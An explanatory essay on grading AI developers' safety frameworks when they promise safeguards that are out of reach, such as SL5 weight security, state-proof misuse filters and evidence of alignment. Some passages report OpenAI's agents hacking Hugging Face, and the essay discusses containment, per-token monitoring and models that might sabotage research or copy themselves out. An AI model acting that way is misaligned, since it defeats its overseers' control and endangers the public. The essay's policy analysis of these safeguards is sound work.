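# Whether Out-of-Reach Safeguard Promises Should Lower an AI Safety Framework's Grade

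## What is a safety framework, and what does it promise?

A safety framework is a policy in which an AI developer sets out how it will keep catastrophic risks from its models at an acceptable level. Such risks include a model helping someone build a biological weapon, large automated cyberattacks, and people losing control of an AI system. Developers publish these policies under names such as Responsible Scaling Policy, Preparedness Framework and Frontier Safety Framework. Outside researchers and campaign groups grade the frameworks, and regulators may eventually do so too.

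Much of what a developer promises in a safety framework concerns safeguards, which are measures that reduce the risk from a model, like blocking harmful requests or preventing theft of the model. Some of these safeguards exist today. The developer promises others for more capable future models, and it may not know how to build them. For example, version 2.2 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, described a level of ability called AI R&D-5, at which a model could dramatically speed up AI progress. For such a model, that version, which Anthropic replaced in February 2026, required at least enough security to stop state-level adversaries from stealing the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy and run. Anthropic expected that an even higher standard might be needed.

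That requirement went far beyond the company's security at the time. When version 2.2 took effect, Anthropic held its models to a standard meant for opportunistic attackers. The next standard up, ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3), did not cover state programmes that specifically target the company. RAND, an American research institute, puts the most capable of those states at the top of its five-level scale for the security of model weights. Suppose a model reaches AI R&D-5 while no company can keep such attackers out. The requirement would fit the danger, but Anthropic could not meet it, and a grader would have to decide whether it makes Anthropic's document better or worse. Anthropic itself described its required safeguards as "achievable with sufficient investment and advance planning".

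### The parts of a framework

*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024), a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI research institute, divides the typical framework into four parts.

In the risk identification section, the developer explains how its systems could lead to catastrophe and which abilities would make this possible. Alaga and colleagues define a catastrophe as anything that causes at least 10,000 deaths or $100 billion in damage, a threshold they admit is somewhat arbitrary. There is no universal standard for acceptable risk, so each developer sets its own.

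Risk assessment means gathering evidence about what a model can do, mostly through tests called evaluations. Risk mitigation covers the safeguards the developer will put in place at each level of ability, and usually "red lines" at which it must stop and reconsider. Governance covers how the company makes sure it follows its own policy. Under version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic had a Responsible Scaling Officer to oversee this work, let staff report breaches anonymously, and planned to commission an outside review of its procedures about once a year.

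Published frameworks don't all follow this pattern. METR, a non-profit that helped invent such frameworks in 2023, compared twelve of them in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (December 2025). All twelve contained safeguards for deployed models and eleven had measures to protect model weights, but only nine set out conditions for halting deployment and only eight for halting development. A grader therefore cannot assume that every promised safeguard is backed by a promise to halt deployment or development.

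How much a framework promises also depends on its wording. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025), a SaferAI study, found that most developers hedge significant steps such as pausing with phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate", and often leave it unclear who makes the final decision. A developer that writes "we may consider strengthening security" has promised almost nothing. The problem of undeliverable safeguards therefore arises only for developers that make fairly firm commitments.

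### One commitment, from trigger to pause

Most of the firm promises are if-then commitments. If a model reaches a certain level of ability, called a capability threshold, the developer must have a specified safeguard in place. Stelling and colleagues describe the same structure as a pair of measurements, one of risk and one of how well the safeguards work. When the risk measure reaches its threshold, the safeguard measure must reach its own. If it cannot, the developer should pause until it can.

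Version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework spells out one such commitment in full. Its threshold, CBRN-3, is the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and use them. Anthropic measured this help against what the same people could do with the online resources available in 2023, given funding and up to a year.

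Anthropic began with a quick check of whether a model had reached the threshold. It ran a full assessment if the model's "effective compute", which combines training computation with better algorithms, had grown at least fourfold since the last full assessment, or if six months' worth of improved fine-tuning and similar methods had accumulated. For this assessment, it tested versions of the model without safety training, so that refusals would not hide what the model could do. If Anthropic could not show that the model was far enough below the threshold, it would act as though the model had crossed it.

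Crossing it triggered the ASL-3 safeguards, which required Anthropic to make its deployed models robust against persistent attempts at misuse and to protect the weights against criminal hackers, terrorist groups, corporate spies and most insiders. The company expected the security measures alone to need roughly 5 to 10 per cent of its employees. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer would then judge from a written report whether the company had met the standard.

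A fallback is what a developer does when a promised safeguard is not ready. It can pause, use a weaker measure, or carry on. Anthropic said it would first look for interim measures that were quicker to set up but gave the same level of assurance, such as switching to a less capable model for dangerous subjects or keeping the weights on an isolated network. If that failed, it would withdraw the model from use, or delete the weights if the problem was security. It also promised not to train any model as capable or more capable until the ASL-3 security standard was in place, and to pause any training run that reached that level of capability. This last promise is a pause clause, which commits a developer to stop training or deployment until the required safeguard exists.

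Version 2.2 also had an escape clause, which lets a developer lower its requirements, usually because a competitor has gone ahead without them. Under a footnote to the paragraph on changing the policy, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if another developer passed a capability threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection, and this posed a serious risk to the world. The reasoning was that Anthropic's own contribution to the danger would then be small. In that case, it would publicly acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. Unlike a fallback, which applies when the developer itself isn't ready, an escape clause depends on what another developer does, so a company with a strict pause clause may still be free to drop the requirement that the clause enforces.

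In these terms, the AI R&D-5 case looks rather different from CBRN-3. Anthropic defined the trigger with some precision. It estimated that between 2018 and 2024 the computation used for leading models grew about 4.2-fold a year, that better algorithms were worth another factor of 2.8, and that improvements made after training were worth about 3. Together these multiply to roughly 35 a year. A model would meet the threshold if it compressed two years of such progress into one, and 35 squared is a little over 1,200, which Anthropic rounded to 1,000. Anthropic described the safeguard only in a single phrase about state-level theft. The step-by-step fallback applied to ASL-3 and did not mention the higher standard. If a model reached AI R&D-5 too early, Anthropic had made only a general commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate protection, and had said it would describe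 the required safeguards before training or deploying any model that reached the threshold.

On 1 September 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, announced that its model Astra had reached such a threshold, the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, which is the strictest in its framework. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the model can, with the right tools and access, find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. The framework calls for safeguards before release at "High", the level below, and during development at "Critical". Two weeks before the announcement, Constantin (2026) had reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting the framework. In November, OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it was pausing internal training,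 or holding back models such as GPT-6.1 Astra, when it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

### Who writes them, and who grades them

Twelve developers had published a framework by late 2025: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. Most did so after the AI Seoul Summit of May 2024, where sixteen companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments; four more joined later. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index of the documents, listed six signatories that had published no framework, including Mistral of France and Zhipu of China. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), a study of how developers revise their frameworks, still counted twelve developers with a framework in September 2026.

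Companies revise their safety frameworks. Zhu collected nine labelled versions of Anthropic's policy, five of xAI's and four of Google DeepMind's. The newest Anthropic version in METR's *Published company policies* is 3.4, eight revisions after the first version of September 2023. A grade for version 2.2 applies to a promise that Anthropic no longer makes in that form. Zhu recommends that anyone who scores a framework name the version and score it again after each revision.

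The graders so far come mainly from research institutes and non-profits. Alaga and colleagues proposed a rubric with grades from A to F, and SaferAI scored all twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, publishes the *AI Safety Index* (2026). For the index, seven outside experts gave nine companies letter grades on six subjects, including safety frameworks. The institute told four of the nine (DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud, Mistral and Z.ai, formerly Zhipu) to publish a full framework.

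Regulators already have these frameworks, though they do not grade them. Developers that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI must give their framework to the EU's AI Office and, as Zhu notes, send it each update within five business days. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and to justify any material change within thirty days. Stelling and colleagues point out that the law allows fines of up to $1 million each time a company violates its own framework, though what counts as a violation remains unclear. A promise that a developer cannot keep could therefore bring legal liability as well as embarrassment, at least if it appears in the document the law covers. Anthropic publishes a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet California's requirement.

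More laws may follow the same model. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, found that the US state bills that became law by June 2026 were the modest ones that mirror existing industry practice, and suggested that they could serve as a blueprint for federal legislation. What companies write in their frameworks today may therefore shape what governments later require.

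### What a grade is for

Alaga and colleagues give several reasons for grading safety frameworks. A grader may find faults that the developer can then fix, as peer review does for a scientific paper. Public grades may also encourage better frameworks, since many AI companies want a reputation for responsibility and might compete for the top mark. The public, which mostly lacks the expertise to judge frameworks, learns whether a company is "safety washing", or claiming that its framework is better than it is. Grading also gives regulators, who may one day have to rule on frameworks, time to develop the skill.

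These purposes conflict when a safeguard is out of reach, meaning that the developer cannot deliver it by the time its framework would require it. A grader looking for faults will want to record the gap between what the framework requires and what the company can do now. A newspaper reader who sees a high mark may think the protection exists. A grader who wants to reward better documents has to consider how this year's marks will affect what developers write next year, which could be a reason for either leniency or severity.

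### The two positions

One side argues that promising a safeguard that is still out of reach should not lower a developer's grade. Naming the safeguard that a dangerous model would need sets a research agenda, gives the developer's staff a target, and shows governments and rivals how much protection the developer thinks is needed. On this view, a low grade punishes the developer for describing the problem accurately.

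The other side argues that a developer misleads its readers when it promises safeguards it cannot deliver, even if it hopes to deliver them. The promise looks like protection until a model reaches the threshold. The company must then either stop, at great commercial cost, or rewrite the promise. Critics expect it to rewrite, so they would lower the grade at the outset.

Both positions rest partly on facts that people can check. These include which safeguards really are out of reach, and whether the obstacle is missing knowledge or a lack of money and will. They also include whether making the promise leads developers to work faster, and what developers have done with such promises as the thresholds drew near. Honesty is a separate question, because a company may break a promise it made in good faith, or keep one it never expected to be tested on.

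A satisfactory answer would also have to work as a grading rule, which can be tested on version 2.2. If deleting the AI R&D-5 requirement would raise the policy's grade, the rule rewards developers for not saying what their future models will need. If making the requirement stricter, with no budget or plan for meeting it, would raise the grade, the rule rewards empty promises. The harder case between these is a developer that cannot build the safeguard yet but has a funded plan for doing so and has stated what it will do if the plan runs late.

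## Which promised safeguards are out of reach, and why?

A funded plan helps only if the obstacle is a lack of money and time. Developers can fail to deliver a safeguard on schedule for several different reasons, some of which no amount of money would fix.

### Five reasons

Some promised safeguards are out of reach because the science does not exist. Developers train their models on data from outside the company, and an attacker can plant material in it that makes a model misbehave later. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for defending AI systems against the strongest state attackers, would require developers to screen all such data. It also describes reliable detection as an open research problem and reports that the best available defences do not hold up against sophisticated adversaries, so no developer can honestly say when reliable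 screening will be possible.

In other cases the measure exists, but a company needs a government's help to carry it out. Governments use clearance programmes, backed by legal powers, to screen the people who handle their secrets. Thiergart and colleagues designed a five-tier substitute for private companies, with stricter vetting and monitoring for people who have more access to the model. They consider it as close as a private company can get to a government clearance, but leave open whether that is close enough.

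A safeguard may also take longer to build than the next model. The chips that run large models need built-in protection against an attacker who has taken over the rest of the computer, and chip makers take years to develop it. A developer that asks for it only when a model crosses its threshold will probably get it several models too late.

Some safeguards work only if competitors adopt them too. A company can train its model to refuse questions about weapons, but a rival's equally capable model may answer them. The same goes for limits on capability. In November 2026 OpenAI proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI systems may surpass human abilities. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), the company cited the competitive disadvantage of its own pause in September as a reason for common standards. OpenAI could follow such a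 limit alone and accept the disadvantage, but a rival could still build the more powerful system.

For other safeguards, nobody knows whether they are within reach. RAND (2024) asked security experts what it would take to protect a model against the most capable states. Some thought measures meant for criminal gangs would be enough, while others thought no system could ever significantly hinder such states. If the first group is right, some companies may be close to keeping a promise to protect their models against these states.

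Several of these obstacles can apply to one promise, and nearly all of them apply to the promise to protect model weights from states.

### Protecting the weights

A thief who copies a model's weights can run the model without the developer's filters or monitoring. RAND interviewed 32 experts, including six government security specialists and fourteen senior employees of leading AI companies, to work out how companies could prevent such theft. The resulting report, *Securing AI Model Weights*, lists 38 ways to steal weights, from exploiting out-of-date software to bribery and armed break-ins. It also defines five security levels, each based on the attackers that a system at that level should withstand.

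| Level | Attackers the system should stop | Some of the measures RAND lists |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and attacks aimed at nobody in particular | Multifactor login, commercial security products |
| SL2 | Professionals who make opportunistic or moderate efforts | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, terrorist groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Tightly restricted access to the weights, two independent security layers |
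| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups, which can mount more than 100 a year | Limits built into hardware, four independent layers |
| SL5 | The handful of operations to which the most capable states give top priority | A completely isolated network, eight independent layers |

At SL4, a company stops relying on software alone for its most important protections. One measure is a hardware limit on how fast data can leave the place where the weights are stored. Large models take up terabytes, and at a limit of one megabyte per second, copying a single terabyte takes more than eleven days, which gives defenders time to notice. RAND's experts argued heatedly about this measure, with some calling it extremely useful and others expecting it to fail and get in the way of legitimate work. RAND also wanted companies to audit the code in their hardware, vet their investors, and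 encrypt the weights even while a chip is computing with them. It considered this last technique, called confidential computing, feasible in the near term but not ready for commercial use in mid-2024.

RAND wrote, "Achieving SL5 is currently not possible." It did not say the same of SL4. RAND deliberately left out of its SL5 list any measure that would need novel research or whose feasibility was unknown. Companies lacked equipment that engineers still had to develop, buildings and procedures that take years to set up, and probably help from national security agencies. A company at SL5 would keep its weights on a network with no outside connection, except where it used them to serve customers, and would protect them as governments protect top-secret material.

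Much of the difficulty comes from the exception for serving customers. A developer that sells access to a model has to connect it to the internet somehow, and RAND did not believe that standard methods could defend an internet-connected system against a determined state. It recommended developing special devices that hold the weights and let only answers out. A company willing to keep its most dangerous model offline could protect it more easily, but would lose the revenue.

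Even reaching SL5 would bring limited assurance. RAND described a system at each lower level as one that can "likely" stop the relevant attackers, but at SL5 it required only a plausible claim that the system would stop most of them.

Since then, the main published attempt to make SL5 achievable has come from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that began work in March 2025. Thiergart and colleagues wrote its draft standard. The task force's technical group has about 100 members, including security engineers from leading AI companies. The task force wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch to it within six months of deciding to do so. It plans defenses against an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 skilled people, several years and up to $1 billion.

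In the draft, the weights sit in "weight enclaves", each inside a single building, on a network with no outside connections. The enclaves physically cap outgoing data, and people must carry anything larger on encrypted storage devices. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that this might make it impractical to train one model across several sites. They also found gaps in the chips' security. On NVIDIA's Blackwell processors, for example, memory protection depends on the computer's main processor rather than the AI chip itself, and the security that chip makers sell does not cover physical attacks.

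The draft mainly covers measures that companies must start years ahead. Many further controls are expected, and it does not yet include defences specific to a model that tries to sabotage research or copy itself out. SL5 had progressed from a list in 2024 to a partial design by March 2026, but nobody had built it.

The task force designed SL5 mainly for a company close to fully automating AI research, the kind of ability that Anthropic's AI R&D-5 threshold described. Thiergart and colleagues cite OpenAI's expectation of having automated researchers by 2028. If both schedules hold, SL5 will be ready at about the same time as those researchers, or a year later.

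Experts disagree about how much security private companies can achieve on their own. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, a 2025 proposal for governing AI, envisages companies seeking advice and support from intelligence agencies at the upper end of SL4 and at SL5. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, goes further, claiming that SL5 needs measures "far beyond what private firms can provide", including counterintelligence support and physical isolation at secure sites. By contrast, the task force thinks companies can build the isolated sites themselves, and it treats the need for government vetting as an open question. The dispute matters to a grader because a company that could reach SL5 with enough investment deserves less sympathy for falling short than one waiting for a law to change.

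Companies also have too little financial incentive to invest in security. Nevo argues in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that they underinvest because they would bear only a fraction of the harm from a breach. Each further layer of security costs more than the last, according to *AI Security Priorities*, while most of the benefit goes to society. To address this, Nevo proposed a national programme to reach SL5 in a series of policy essays from the Institute for Progress (IFP) in Washington.

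No company publishes its security level. In *Security*, an undated talk hosted by the research group FAR.AI, the speaker guessed that most leading developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, with perhaps a few starting on parts of SL4. If this one person's estimate is roughly right, most companies still have two levels to complete before they reach SL5.

Even if a developer secured its weights, a state could steal the methods for building the model and train its own. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (July 2026) extended the five-level approach to such methods and identified 44 ways to obtain them. Unlike weights, methods exist in many places, including documents, conversations and employees' heads, and an attacker might learn an important one from a glimpse of a screen. A framework that promises only to protect weights therefore does not promise to keep a dangerous capability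 from a rival state.

The wording of these promises therefore matters. A promise to stop "state-level" theft could mean SL4, which seems achievable with years of work, money and some loss of convenience. It could also mean SL5, which money alone may not be enough to reach. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy used such a phrase without specifying which level.

### Resisting misuse by states

States might also misuse a model through ordinary access, by asking it for help with weapons or cyberattacks. RAND set this problem aside in 2024, and its five levels barely cover it.

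Since May 2025, Anthropic has applied ASL-3 measures to its deployed models, mainly to address people with fairly modest resources and expertise who want help with chemical or biological weapons. The company uses classifiers, which are programs that check what users ask and what the model answers and block dangerous content. These proved achievable at reasonable cost.

Anthropic has been much less confident about resisting states. When it announced version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic (2026) recalled that it had expected strong resistance to misuse by state-level actors to be "difficult or impossible for Anthropic to accomplish unilaterally". It had hoped that governments would see the danger and help by the time its models needed such protection. By February 2026 it had concluded that governments were acting slowly, and that the safeguards it had promised for its most capable models might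 be impossible without collective action.

This is weaker evidence than RAND's. Anthropic was explaining why it was giving up the requirement, so it had an interest in showing that the requirement was unreasonable. It illustrated the difficulty by quoting RAND's judgement on SL5, which concerns theft, not misuse. It cited no comparable study of how well filters withstand attacks by a state.

The problem is still probably hard. A state can assign many experts to evading safeguards for a long time. Much of the help they would want, such as with software or laboratory methods, looks like ordinary professional work, so a filter strict enough to block it would also block many honest users. Recognising a request written to deceive a model is also closely related to the detection problem that Thiergart and colleagues regard as unsolved.

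Some obstacles lie outside the filter. If a state can steal the weights, it can run the model without the filter, so a promise of state-proof filters is worth little without SL4 or SL5 security. If a competitor offers an equally capable model with weaker filters, the state can use that one instead. A developer could avoid much of the problem by offering its most capable model only to a small group of vetted users, so the safeguard may be achievable for a restricted product but not for a public one.

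Nobody has settled what would count as success either. Anthropic left its safeguards above ASL-3 largely undefined. In February 2026 it said that it could have defined them in a way that made them easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the policy's intent. Without an agreed test, a grader can't say how far a company falls short of its promise.

### Showing that a model will behave as intended

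The third safeguard is evidence that a highly capable model won't act against its developers' wishes, for example by deceiving them or evading their controls. Researchers call a model that does what its developers intend "aligned".

Safety engineers already present this kind of evidence in a safety case, which Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) define in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Industries where failures can kill have used safety cases for years.

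OpenAI began to adopt safety cases after its own AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026), it argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation, ideally a safety case, before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for success. But OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admitted that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of ability adds its own complexity.

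OpenAI did recommend steps that developers can take now. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, these include not rewarding models for cheating on training tasks, keeping records that an agent can't alter, and automatically pausing a training run when a monitor raises a serious alarm. The guidelines covered only reinforcement learning, and OpenAI said they did not extend to using a model internally or releasing it.

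Most of these steps are ways of containing and watching a model, and they can be demanding. *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that OpenAI said in August that its monitoring checked activity at every token, or fragment of text, and aimed to send an alert within 30 minutes of a concern. OpenAI estimated that this added 20 per cent to the computing cost of the activity it monitored. Engineers can test and improve measures like these, but the measures do not show what the model would do if they failed.

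In November 2026 OpenAI wrote that it "cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm", and that it therefore trains its most capable models without access to the live internet. It also uses teams of its strongest models to keep attacking its own containment. After Hugging Face, it no longer trusts isolation alone, so it combines several layers of protection. A company usually has little to gain from admitting that its product might misbehave, so this admission deserves more weight than a claim of success would.

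Anthropic's February 2026 roadmap included measures to make sure its Claude models follow a document describing how they should behave. This was a goal for future work, not a claim that the company could already prove the models follow the document.

The target is still vague. On 22 November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that developers agree not to cross certain capability limits until people's ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reaches a concrete milestone. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) reported that he suggested one example, a successor to today's methods of monitoring a model's written reasoning, but did not specify the milestone, how to measure it or who would check. On 30 November, Anews reported, OpenAI's leaders warned that even a model designed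 to follow human intentions could be hard to control if it far exceeded human understanding. On present evidence, the science is more clearly missing for this safeguard than for any other.

### What a pause clause changes

So far, "out of reach" has described the safeguard. Whether the promise is out of reach depends on its wording.

Under a commitment with a pause clause, if a model reaches capability X, the developer must either have safeguard Y in place or pause. The developer may have no control over whether Y exists, but it can always pause, so it can keep the promise however difficult Y is.

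Without the pause clause, the developer breaks the promise as soon as a model reaches X without Y. If Y is out of reach, it will by definition be missing when the developer needs it, so the promise will fail if any model reaches X. With the clause, promising an out-of-reach safeguard amounts to promising to pause if a model reaches X.

A developer that promises not to proceed until it meets a condition can keep that promise by pausing, even if nobody yet knows how to meet the condition. Help Net Security reported that in August 2026 OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it gathered more evidence of alignment. Pausing did not require a finished science of alignment. In an early comparison of three frameworks, METR found conditions for halting both development and deployment, which some later frameworks lack.

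The details of a pause clause can change what it is worth, as these cases show.

| What the framework promises | What happens when a model crosses the threshold | What the promise amounts to |
|---|---|---|
| Filters against amateur misuse, or a pause | The filters are ready | The safeguard |
| SL5 for weights, or a pause in training with existing weights deleted | SL5 is missing, so the developer stops and deletes them | A pause |
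| SL5 for weights, with no pause clause | SL5 is missing and the developer carries on | A promise that fails |
| SL5 for weights, or a pause in release only | The developer holds the model back, but a state can still steal it | A delay in sales |
| SL5 for weights, or a pause, with an escape clause | A competitor goes ahead and the developer lowers the requirement | A pause for as long as competitors hold back |
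| Evidence of alignment, or a pause, with no stated test | The developer judges its own evidence | A pause that the developer can end at will |

Pausing release does not protect a model's weights, which exist before release. A developer may discover only after training that a model has crossed a threshold, and by then the weights can already be stolen. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy covered this gap for ASL-3 with promises about deleting weights and pausing training. Pausing release leaves a similar gap when a developer lacks evidence of alignment, since a model used only inside the company could still do harm.

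A pause clause is also weak if its trigger is unclear. Anthropic reported in 2026 that its capability levels were far more ambiguous than it had expected. Some models had clearly come close to a threshold, but the tests could not show whether they had crossed it. The company says it put the safeguards in place anyway. A developer can't take that precaution when the safeguard is out of reach, so the same uncertainty would force it to choose between an expensive pause and a judgement that the model was still just below the threshold.

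How long a pause would last depends on why the safeguard is out of reach. Suppose a model crossed a threshold requiring SL5 at the start of 2027, and the SL5 Task Force met its target of 2028 or 2029. The developer would have to pause for one to three years, and it could tell its staff and investors roughly what it was waiting for. There is no similar estimate for evidence of alignment, because nobody has yet said what evidence would be enough. A developer that promised to pause until it had that evidence would be promising to pause for an unknown time, possibly permanently.

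## How do existing rubrics score a promise that cannot be met?

Alaga and colleagues, SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute have each published a method for grading safety frameworks. Only Alaga and colleagues tell graders to consider whether the developer can do what it promises. A promise of SL5 security can therefore lower a developer's grade under Alaga and colleagues' rubric and raise it under SaferAI's.

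### Credibility and feasibility

The rubric of Alaga and colleagues has seven criteria in three groups. Each criterion has two to four indicators, 21 in all, which are more specific questions to help the grader reach a judgement.

| Group | Criterion | What the grader judges |
|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness | Credibility | Whether the framework would keep risks acceptable if the company followed it |
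| Effectiveness | Robustness | Whether it allows for uncertainty, for example with safety margins |
| Adherence | Feasibility | How hard the commitments are to meet |
| Adherence | Compliance | How likely the company is to keep them |
| Adherence | Empowerment | Whether the staff who carry out the framework have the resources and independence to do so |
| Assurance | Transparency | Whether outsiders can understand the commitments and the reasons for them |
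| Assurance | External scrutiny | Whether third parties review the framework and how the company applies it |

Graders mark each criterion from A to F. An A means that any further improvement would be marginal, and an F means that almost every part needs work. The marks also reflect effort. An A requires the company's effort to be clearly in proportion to the stakes, and a C means that it falls just short.

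Feasibility belongs to the adherence group because it helps a grader predict whether the company will keep its word. Alaga and colleagues had in mind a developer that relies on a commitment to control a risk, then finds that it cannot keep the commitment. A low feasibility mark means the grader expects the company to fail to keep the promise, though it may have made the promise in good faith.

The first of the criterion's three indicators is commitment difficulty. The grader considers whether the necessary science and technology exist, whether they will exist by the time the framework requires them, and whether anyone else has already done the same thing. Anthropic's filters against amateur weapon-makers pass easily, since the company already runs them. SL5 is harder to judge, because most of the science exists but some of the equipment does not. Governments keep secrets on isolated networks,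 but unlike AI companies, they don't also sell the public access to what they are protecting.

To decide whether SL5 will exist in time, a grader has to forecast both when the safeguard will be ready and when a model will cross the threshold. A promise that the company would break if a model crossed the threshold in 2027 could be one it keeps if that happened in 2031. The grade therefore depends on the pace of AI progress, and a grader might have to lower it from one year to the next even if the framework has not changed.

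Developer competence, the next indicator, covers the staff's knowledge, skills and experience. A record of similar work counts in a company's favour, and a company that lacks expertise can make up for it by hiring, training or working with partners. The last indicator, resources committed, covers time, money and talent. Alaga and colleagues add that a company needs social and political capital if its commitments depend on unusual collaborations or favourable treatment by regulators. SL5 is such a commitment if, as some experts believe, a company can't reach it without help from intelligence agencies.

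A grader can give a plan some credit under the competence and resources indicators. Suppose two companies promise SL5 security, and one has hired a large security team and begun work on an isolated site while the other has done nothing. Their commitments are equally difficult, but the first company deserves a better mark for feasibility. The grader must decide how much better, because Alaga and colleagues do not explain how to combine the three indicators. One grader could fail both companies on the grounds that nobody can build SL5 yet, and another could put them two grades apart.

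The grader also needs to know what each company is spending, which outsiders rarely know. Alaga and colleagues suggest three ways to apply the rubric. Independent experts could fill in a survey, or they could take part in a Delphi study, in which they read one another's anonymised reasons, discuss them and then revise their marks. Auditors could also read confidential documents and interview staff. Audits are the slowest and probably the most expensive option, but Alaga and colleagues consider them particularly useful for four criteria, including feasibility. An expert who answers a survey from public documents would mostly be guessing whether a company had hired enough security engineers.

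To judge a framework's credibility, a grader assumes that the company follows it. For the AI R&D-5 security requirement in version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, this means assuming that states can't steal a model that could dramatically speed up AI progress. That closes one obvious route to disaster, so the strict requirement earns a better credibility mark than a lax one would. The same strictness counts against it on feasibility, where the grader considers whether Anthropic could meet the requirement at all.

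The gain in credibility is limited, however. Alaga and colleagues want graders to look for empirical evidence that the measures work, a clear causal explanation, and agreement among experts. There can be little empirical evidence for a system that nobody has built, and experts disagree about SL5.

Still, Alaga and colleagues clearly wanted to give credit for more than what companies can do now. They suggest that under an ideal framework, a company might train no frontier models until someone can formally verify that the models are safe. Nobody can do that today, so their example of an ideal framework combines an out-of-reach safeguard with a commitment to pause until it is available.

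A clause that lets a developer pause instead of putting a promised safeguard in place makes feasibility harder to grade. Alaga and colleagues define feasibility in their summary as the difficulty of meeting the commitments, but in their longer explanation they tell graders to judge whether the proposed safety measures are realistic. For a simple promise, these amount to the same thing. But if a developer promises SL5 or a pause, SL5 is unrealistic while the commitment is technically easy to meet, since the developer only has to stop. A grader who follows the summary would give a good mark for feasibility and then consider, under compliance, whether a company with investors and competitors really would stop. A grader who follows the longer explanation would give a poor mark for feasibility.

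### Turning seven marks into one

Alaga and colleagues advise against a single overall grade because they think it would lose important detail. They also don't weight the seven criteria, although they doubt that all of them matter equally. They point out that a framework with an F for credibility and robustness would not deserve praise, even with an A for everything else.

They expect readers to average the marks anyway, and if all seven count equally, an out-of-reach safeguard that raises credibility by one grade and lowers feasibility by one grade leaves the average where it was. In a footnote they suggest a possible alternative, which is to multiply the three groups together, each with its own weight:

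(weight 1 × Effectiveness) × (weight 2 × Adherence) × (weight 3 × Assurance)

The weights in this formula don't affect how frameworks rank, because doubling the weight on effectiveness, for example, doubles every framework's total. To make effectiveness count for more, a grader would have to raise it to a power, such as by squaring it.

Multiplying the scores matters because one very low score can greatly reduce the total. If an A is worth 4 points and an F nothing, a framework with an A for both effectiveness and assurance and an F for adherence averages about 2.7, but its scores multiply to zero. An out-of-reach promise would rarely lower the total that much by itself, since feasibility is only one of the three adherence criteria. The company would also have to do very badly on the other two, compliance and empowerment.

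### SaferAI scores the wording

SaferAI's assessment of December 2025 covers only the twelve published frameworks. Its researchers left out model documentation and research papers because these may describe what a company did once, while a framework is a formal commitment to keep doing it. They grouped their 65 criteria under four equally weighted headings: risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment, and risk governance. On each criterion a framework scores from 0 per cent, if the company does not mention the subject, to 100 per cent, if the company addresses it to the highest possible standard. Firm commitments score higher than phrases like "we may consider". One or two researchers did the initial scoring, and two more reviewed all the results.

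Anthropic scored highest at 34 per cent, followed by OpenAI at 33, and Cohere scored lowest at 8. The median was 18 per cent. SaferAI adapted its criteria from much older industries, and accepts that low scores may be natural in a field this young.

SaferAI also calculated what a company would score if it copied the best existing provision on every criterion. This "peer ceiling" was 54 per cent, three times the median, and SaferAI concluded that companies could score higher within current constraints. That conclusion holds for the documents, but the ceiling reflects only what companies have written, so one company's undeliverable promise can raise it for all of them. A grader therefore can't use it to judge how much protection the industry could provide today.

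SaferAI acknowledges that its researchers checked whether a framework describes the required processes but could not check whether those processes were any good. For example, they note that a company could score well for having capability thresholds even if the thresholds were set too high to catch a dangerous model in time. The researchers also took each framework at face value, and warned that public scores may encourage companies to make strong commitments mainly to improve their reputation.

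If SaferAI scores only the wording, an out-of-reach promise should do as well as a deliverable one that is equally clear and firm. Its scores for security bear this out. One criterion covers how clearly a company states the level of protection its model weights must have. G42, a technology group from the United Arab Emirates, got the top score of 90 per cent for a requirement that theft by a malicious organisation, including a state-sponsored one, be "highly unlikely". Google DeepMind got 75 per cent for citing RAND's security levels and giving its reasons for each. OpenAI got 10 per cent because it declined to say how much security would be enough. SaferAI's reasons for these scores concern how specific the companies were, and do not touch on whether G42 could keep out a state. (SaferAI discloses that it helped to write G42's framework.)

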